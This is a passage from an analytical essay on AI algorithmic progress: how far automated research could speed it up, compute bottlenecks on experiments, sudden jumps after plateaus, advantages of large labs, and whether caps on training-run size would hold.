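If refinements supply only a small share of the gain, accelerating them speeds up overall progress less, but there is still no ceiling on the speed-up. To make progress ten times faster overall, refinements have to arrive 16 times as fast if they supply 60% of the gain, and 76 times as fast if they supply 12%. If the rate of refinements keeps doubling as AI improves, the smaller share delays the tenfold speed-up by only a little over two doublings.

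This holds only while there are refinements left to find. Suppose a new approach arrives every five years and brings enough refinements to occupy human researchers until the next one. AI that works ten times as fast finds them all in six months. With s = 0.6, progress runs at 6.4 times its old pace for those six months and at 0.4 times for the next four and a half years. The average speed-up over the five years is exactly 1x, and it would be the same with s = 0.12 or any other share. The lab gets no more improvements than before, but it gets them earlier in each cycle, which may be worth a lot commercially.

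The number of refinements left to find therefore matters more than their historical share. If each approach has three times as many refinements as people would have found before moving on, AI can at most triple the gains from refinements over a full cycle, however fast it works. The evidence on how many remain is mixed. Computer science papers contained fewer and fewer new ideas after each recent breakthrough. But in the nanoGPT optimizer contest, people found another 11% after agents had done 10,000 runs, so the agents had not exhausted the refinements available there.

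The formula also assumes that refinements and new approaches add up independently. If the two kinds of work had to be done in sequence, and refinements took up 60% of the time, making refinements ten times faster would speed up the whole process by only 1/(0.06 + 0.4), or 2.2x. This sequential model may be more accurate when a new approach looks worse than the old one until somebody has refined it.

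### Why the historical 12% is the wrong input

In the pretraining reconstruction, the refinements and mixture-of-experts models together supplied 12% of the log gain, which gives s = 0.12. The other 88% includes about 19% of the total that came from using the Transformer in larger runs rather than from discovery, and that part disappears if budgets stop growing. In that case, with k = 10 and discoveries like the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction continuing at their old pace, the result is 1.2 + 0.69, or 1.9x instead of 2.1x.

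The period matters even more. The reconstruction begins in 2012, so it includes the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, the only large change of architecture in the record. After that switch, the remaining log gain is about 3.8, of which 40% came from larger budgets, 35% from the Chinchilla correction, and 25% from everything else. The Chinchilla correction improved part of an existing approach, so it counts as a large refinement by the definition used here. Refinements therefore make up 60% of the gain after the switch, or 100% excluding the part from larger budgets, because the reconstruction contains no new approach after 2017.

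The same data therefore give 12%, 60% or 100%. The 12% figure suits a forecast over decades, in which another change like the Transformer may occur. The 100% figure suits the next few years within the current approach, but progress of that kind has been slow. At a fixed budget of 10^18 FLOP, the improvements other than the Transformer gave less than 3x over eight years. If such improvements arrived ten times as fast, the same gain would take about ten months, provided enough of them exist.

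The value of k also differs between refinements. Changes that take little compute to test and are easy to check may have a far higher k than the Chinchilla correction, for which small experiments can give the opposite of the correct result.

### Compute for experiments

The number of experiments can't grow as fast as the number of automated researchers if every experiment needs scarce chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labs can use more researchers in place of compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for fixed compute, but if it is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research output no matter how many AI researchers a lab runs.

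One study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research compute can substitute for staff. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the labs bought far more research compute per employee, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. On this estimate, compute and staff are good substitutes, and an intelligence explosion is possible.

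The answer reverses if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Compute became cheaper, but the runs grew so much that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. With this adjustment the elasticity is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so additional researchers would add almost nothing without additional large experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help either. They improve the experiments and the final training run in the same proportion, so the lab can still afford only as many near-frontier experiments as before. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, by enough that a constant human staff could also have set one off. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

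The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. That assumption effectively holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which they say could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The disagreement is about how much a lab can learn about a large run from a small experiment. If the Transformer is typical, a lab can recognise a large innovation with a tiny fraction of its compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, learning from runs a thousand times smaller gives a lab a one-time thousandfold increase in useful experiments and doesn't remove the ceiling. For research to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs.

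Eth and Davidson think automated researchers might get more progress out of the same hardware. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute, and automated researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and analyse every result in depth. They could also work on things that take little compute, such as prompting and software tools built around a model. Still, Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware. One of their reasons is the same scale dependence that worries Ho. Growing budgets let researchers work on new sizes of model, each with its own easy improvements, but a lab with fixed hardware would stay at one size.

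Training time is another limit. Chan and colleagues note that the largest runs can take three months or more. A lab can avoid this delay for some refinements by repeatedly improving a finished model through post-training, but a new architecture usually has to be trained from scratch. The delay therefore falls mostly on new approaches, which automation already seems to help least.

### A sudden change after a long plateau

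Progress can be fast even when it is concentrated in a few large discoveries. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes is among those who expect people to get close to an approach's maximum efficiency quickly, and he reads the history of language models as modest support for this view.

Byrnes nevertheless expects a sudden jump to superhuman AI, because he thinks a different kind of AI will eventually replace language models. If researchers quickly find most of the improvements an approach allows, a powerful new approach could go from a crude first version to near its best in a short time. He expects the new approach to need little compute and not to depend on training data for its abilities. Researchers could then test changes far faster than with language models, and neither Whitfill and Wu's ceiling nor Forethought's data problems would slow them much.

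In the two-channel illustration, this looks like a long period near 1x followed by a burst. Automation would add to the burst, because AI could work through the new refinements in months instead of years. But Byrnes says the analogy with language models is not very strong evidence, and nobody has found an approach like the one he describes. His argument still shows that an average speed-up can hide when the gains arrive. Two labs could have the same average over a decade if one gained a steady 6% a year and the other gained nothing for nine years and then everything at once. People would have time to react only in the first case.

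### Large developers or one team with a discovery

If progress comes mostly from refinements, whoever can run the most automated researchers has an advantage. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. An AI agent produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. The chips could therefore do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's systems. A lab with a thousandth of the chips would have about 20,000. Many small improvements are also harder to copy than one idea, because a rival has to find out about each of them.

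Large discoveries that depend on scale also favour large developers. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM is about 120x at 10^19 FLOP and about 1,200x at 10^22 FLOP. If two labs with those compute budgets both switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, the gap in their effective compute grows from a thousandfold to about ten-thousandfold.

Josephson expects compute-rich labs to be better at finding such ideas as well, because even their small experiments are large enough to reveal gains that nobody else can see. He concludes that export controls on chips will slow the discovery of large innovations but won't stop progress, because improvements that work at any scale will keep coming.

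DeepSeek shows that the advantage has limits. The final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful H100s. According to Josephson, the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale, so even a developer with restricted access to chips was able to exploit such innovations.

A small team would benefit most from a large discovery that works at every scale and stays secret. With a 100x efficiency gain, a lab with 10^24 FLOP could match a rival using 10^26. Secrecy may not last, because a single idea can be explained in a short paper or a conversation with a former colleague. Ho points out that if others can easily replicate an innovation, a rival catches up soon after each breakthrough, and eventually so does anyone who wants to train a dangerous model on a small budget.

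### Caps on training runs

Some proposals would limit the size of training runs to slow the development of dangerous AI. One, an international agreement discussed in Forethought's notes, would set the cap at 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, which would quickly make the cap ineffective. The proposal therefore also calls for restrictions on AI research, even though it describes them as normally a bad idea.

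If most past gains depended on growing budgets, a cap lasts longer. The table shows what a 10^24 FLOP run could match after five years under three assumptions about progress below the cap:

| Assumed progress | Gain in five years | Equivalent run with today's methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3x a year | 243x | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Doubling every 13 months | 25x | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3x every eight years | 2x | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |

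The 13-month figure comes from Forethought's calculation at 10^18 FLOP and is almost entirely due to the switch to the Transformer, which the last row excludes. Neither that figure nor the last row includes better data or post-training, which would weaken the cap and which automated research could speed up. Josephson adds that improvements that work at small scale make it hard to decide where to set a threshold, since models below it may keep gaining significant abilities.

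The opposite policy looks harder to carry out. *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts this would work, because scale-dependent innovations become easier to notice as compute budgets grow, and a discovery that regulators delayed would bring a larger gain when it was made.

A cap on training runs also leaves a lab free to run as many automated researchers and small experiments as its chips allow. Tadepalli thinks the efficiency of running AI is the more likely bottleneck, and that lowering the returns to efficiency by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion at the central estimate. That margin is very small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, and limiting the size of a single training run wouldn't directly affect those returns. The cap would be least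 useful against the kind of approach Byrnes expects, which could reach human-level ability in a run too small for the limit to apply.
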